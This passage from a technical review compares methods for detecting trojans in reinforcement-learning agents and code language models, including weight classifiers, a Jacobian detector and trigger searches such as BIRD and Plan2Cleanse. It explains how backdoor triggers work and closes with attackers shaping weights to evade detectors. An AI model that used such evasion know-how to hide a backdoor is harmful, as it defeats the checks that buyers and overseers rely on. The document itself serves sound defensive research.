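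A trojan in an agent may not leave this signature. A lava agent has three actions, and when the trigger is present it may have to turn before it can step forward into the lava, so no single action corresponds to the target class. Training can also lower the row of weights for an action the agent took, if the outcome was worse than expected. With only three rows, Dixon's test counts one as an outlier at 90% confidence only if the gap between it and the nearest row covers about 94% of the range. The signature is more likely in an agent trained with TrojDRL's targeted attack, because that agent always takes one chosen action when it sees the trigger. Fields and colleagues did not test either kind of agent.

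### Weight-only detectors on the lava agents

Other forms of weight analysis train a classifier on labeled agents to learn what distinguishes trojaned agents from clean ones, without assuming a particular mark. Reese and colleagues describe two such methods that TrojAI teams ran on the lava agents.

SRI summarized each layer with 100-bin histograms of its weights and eigenvalues, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A classifier that doesn't use the order of the layers then predicted whether the agent had a trojan.

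The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the mean and several measures of overall size, and passed them to standard classifiers built from decision trees. Its detector took 616 seconds to evaluate all the first-round agents and 1,002 seconds for the second round, or roughly three seconds per agent if these were the test sets.

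*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes a third, even simpler detector. Huster and colleagues considered every individual weight and kept the 1,000 that best separated clean from trojaned training models. They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each of these weights by a coefficient, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. They tried seven versions, and the table gives the one with the highest AUC in each round.

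| Detector | First round, AUC | First round, cross-entropy | Second round, AUC | Second round, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI histograms | 0.98 | 0.20 | not reported | not reported |
| ICSI statistics | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Logistic regression on raw weights | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Best rival listed by Huster and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.06 |

Every approach did well in the first round, so the Jacobian detector's 0.99 there is only weak evidence in its favor. The trojans in that round could be detected even from raw weights. Huster and colleagues note that hidden units have no fixed order and that the agents started from random weights. A weight at one position in the file can therefore be informative only if training shifts the weights at that position in much the same way whichever unit ends up there. A trigger that changes every input could plausibly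 have that effect.

In the second round, the raw-weight detector fell to 0.89 at best, and its cross-entropy of 0.69 is what a detector would get by answering 0.5 every time. A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain this, because the detector had 222 training agents across two network designs, and Huster and colleagues say their method generally needs only 50 or so. ICSI's statistics did better, at 0.95.

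The Jacobian detector's 0.98 is higher than both. If all three detectors were tested on the same 296 agents, it leads ICSI by about two standard errors and the raw-weight detector by about four. But they may have been tested on different agents. Huster and colleagues report scores from NIST's leaderboard, while Reese and colleagues do not specify which agents produced the ICSI and Jacobian figures. If those agents were held out of the public training set, the figures are not strictly comparable with scores from the hidden test set.

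The table also does not prove that weight analysis is inferior. Huster and colleagues do not name the rival method that scored 1.0, which could itself be a form of weight analysis.

Unlike a Jacobian classifier, the raw-weight method also can't carry over between the two rounds. It compares weights position by position, so each network design needs its own classifier, and the layers in the second round had different sizes. Layer statistics and histograms are more flexible because their length doesn't depend on layer size.

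Results from other TrojAI rounds suggest that measuring a network's response can reveal more than examining its stored weights. SRI also built histograms from weight gradients, which measure how the network's error changes with each weight, computing the gradients on inputs meant to contain a trigger. Reese and colleagues report that this raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.90 on one set of image classifiers and from 0.67 to 0.91 on a set of malware detectors. On a harder set of object detectors, the AUC was 0.51, no better than chance, possibly because the inputs failed to set off the trojans. The Jacobian method uses neither weight gradients nor triggered inputs, so these gains support it only indirectly.

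### Where weight signatures weaken

Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. Their explanation is that a large network can spread a trojan over many small changes, while a small one has to make larger changes that stand out. They advise caution, because a larger model also gives the classifier more features to learn from the same number of examples.

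Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models that answer questions, where their detector did better on two simpler models than on RoBERTa. The detector also failed on a set of object detectors whose triggers differed between training and testing, scoring no higher than 0.56. But on small image classifiers that the team built themselves, a version that sorts the weights in each layer scored between 0.83 and 1.0 on a type of trigger absent from its training set.

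The final-layer signature seems to be absent from some language models. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024) looked for it in models that judge whether a program is vulnerable or whether two programs do the same thing. The triggers were harmless-looking edits, such as adding a line of code that has no effect. In the trojaned models, the weights for the attacker's class had the same distribution as those for the other class.

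They then froze all the pretrained weights, so that only the final layer could learn the trojan. Some of these models still responded to the trigger more than 60% of the time, yet no clear shift appeared. Hussain and colleagues suggest that the models are too large, or the triggers too subtle, for the trojan to produce a visible change. They examined only the final layer, so their result doesn't rule out signatures elsewhere in the weights.

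The lava agents are tiny by comparison, so although weight analysis succeeded on them, it may not work as well on large agents. The Jacobian may have an advantage here because its size does not grow with the number of weights. But a large network could spread a trojan's effect on the derivatives thinly over many inputs.

### BIRD: restoring the trigger

A trigger search looks for an input that makes the agent fail. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is based on the same hypothesis as the Jacobian detector, that the attacker's false rewards have distorted the agent's value estimate. If the agent expects a high reward whenever the trigger is present, the change to its observations that most increases its expected reward should resemble the trigger.

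BIRD searches for such a change, with penalties that favor small, compact patches over scattered noise. It then runs the agent with the patch added to every observation and measures the real reward. The test is

φ = (R_patch − R_clean) / R_max,

where R_patch and R_clean are the average rewards with and without the patch, and R_max is the largest possible difference. If φ is −0.9 or lower, BIRD reports a trojan. A clean agent's value estimate is honest, so a patch that raises it should leave the real reward unchanged or improve it.

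Chen and colleagues tested five trojaned and five clean policies in each of nine settings, including Atari games and simulated wrestling. The F1 score was perfect in some settings and 0.909 in the Atari game Qbert. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one simulated humanoid tries to block another, it was 0.667, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies as trojaned.

BIRD can also remove the trojan. It resets the 10 to 30 units that respond most strongly to the restored patch, then retrains the agent with the patch present and the true rewards. In the Atari game Breakout, the trojaned agents averaged 298 points normally and 8 with the attacker's trigger. After BIRD, they averaged 320 normally and 269 with the trigger. Ordinary retraining without the patch left the score with the trigger at about 11.

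The method needs the policy, the network that produces the value estimate, and a clean environment to run the agent in. It doesn't need labeled agents, because the −0.9 threshold is fixed in advance.

BIRD's published tests do not include the lava agents, and its assumptions fit them poorly. The first round's trigger changes every input by far more than BIRD's search allows. A triggered lava agent also earns about as much for entering lava as an ordinary agent earns for reaching the goal quickly, so the trigger may barely raise the value estimate. The second round's trigger is a compact patch, a five-square cross, but it too may barely raise the value estimate.

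### PolicyCleanse: training an opponent

In two-player games, an attacker can use the opponent's movements as the trigger. A trojaned humanoid might run normally until its opponent bends a limb in a certain way, then fall over. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes finding such triggers by training an opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect agent's reward.

The opponent acts for 10 steps against humanoids or 40 against four-legged "ants", then stands still for about 50 more while the inspector watches the suspect, because a triggered agent often takes dozens of steps to fail. If a humanoid falls, or an ant's reward drops far below its usual range, the opponent's movements count as a trigger. The inspector repeats the training from several random starting conditions, since the search may succeed from only some of them.

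With enough restarts, PolicyCleanse correctly classified all 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents in each setting. In one experiment by Guo and colleagues, three restarts were enough to catch every trojan. But their lowest reported success rate for a single restart was 11.6%, for ant agents, and at that rate an inspector would need 38 independent restarts for a 99% chance of finding the trigger.

PolicyCleanse doesn't require labeled agents or access to the agent's weights or value estimate. The inspector must be able to run the agent in a two-player simulator and read its rewards. This rules out the lava agents, which have no opponent.

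### Plan2Cleanse: planning instead of training

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, May 2026), by a different team from BIRD's, replaced the trained opponent with a tree search. The search tries sequences of opponent moves in a simulator and spends most of its effort extending those that hurt the suspect agent most. It doesn't examine the agent's internals.

The main measure is the share of random starting conditions from which the search finds a working trigger within 1,000 episodes. The first two rows below cover races between simulated robots. In the other three, the agent controls a wireless network, and the rows differ in how readily its trojan responds to the trigger.

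| Setting | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 99.7% | 60.9% | 3.0% |
| Ant | 94.6% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
| Wireless, high response | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Wireless, moderate response | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
| Wireless, minimal response | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

These figures are percentages of searches, not agents, so PolicyCleanse's 60.9% is consistent with its perfect classification after several restarts. Random moves did almost as well as PolicyCleanse against the ants, so success there is weak evidence of a clever search. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents. It also needed far fewer simulated steps to find a trigger, averaging 46 in the humanoid race against 765 for PolicyCleanse.

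Once a trigger is known, Plan2Cleanse can protect the agent during use without retraining it. When the opponent's move resembles part of the trigger, a second search looks a few steps ahead and replaces the agent's action with a better one. In the humanoid race, this raised the win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. PolicyCleanse did better in the ant race, winning 40.3% of the time to Plan2Cleanse's 31.3%. Replacing an action takes about 2,000 simulated steps in these races but only about 50 for the wireless controller, which took 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

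The Atari version instead covers one square of the screen at a time and checks whether the agent changes its action. This can locate a trigger patch already on the screen, but a buyer who has only clean observations would have no patch to find.

Chen and colleagues list the Jacobian method among existing defenses but did not run it for comparison. The BIRD and PolicyCleanse tests don't include it either, so the accuracy of the Jacobian method and these trigger searches can't be compared directly.

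### Access, cost and proof

The methods differ most in what an inspector must already have.

| Method | Access needed | Labeled agents needed | Work for each suspect agent | Trigger as proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian detector | Network and clean observations | Yes | Derivatives for each observation | No |
| Final-layer test | Weights | No | One sum per class | No, but it names the target class |
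| Trained weight analysis | Weights | Yes | Seconds for the lava agents | No |
| BIRD | Policy, value network and clean environment | No | A search, then test runs | Yes, approximate |
| PolicyCleanse | Agent's actions and rewards in a two-player simulator | No | Training several opponents | Yes |
| Plan2Cleanse | Agent's actions and rewards in a simulator | No | Up to 1,000 episodes per search | Yes, though only a location in Atari |

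A trigger search may be the only practical choice for a buyer without a collection of labeled agents. Weight analysis or Jacobians would take much less work for someone who has such a collection and many agents to check, because most of that work is training the classifier, which happens only once.

A trigger also gives the buyer evidence to show the seller. Reese and colleagues list the lack of a trigger among the main weaknesses of weight analysis, and the Jacobian detector doesn't produce one either. But a working trigger proves only that the agent can be made to fail. It may not come from an attack, since TrojAI found that networks sometimes develop exploitable weaknesses on their own.

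Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis, then running a trigger search on those it flags. The Jacobian detector could do the screening equally well. In the earlier example, searching only the 590 flagged agents would take about 6% of the work of searching all 10,000, and each trigger found would distinguish a dangerous agent from the false alarms. An unsuccessful search would not show that an agent is safe, since it might have a kind of trigger the search doesn't cover.

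### Attackers who know the detector

Reese and colleagues warn that attackers can deliberately shape a model's weights to evade weight-based detectors, and a similar attempt against Jacobians is possible in principle. Fields and colleagues tested their final-layer signature against two such attacks. One hid the signature but created a new one, and the other hid it but somewhat reduced both the model's accuracy and the trigger's effectiveness. The BIRD paper also reports two adaptive attacks. One failed to produce an effective trojan, and BIRD largely removed the trojan that the other planted. Reese and colleagues report no test of the Jacobian detector against an attacker who knew about it, so its scores apply only to trojans that weren't designed to evade it.
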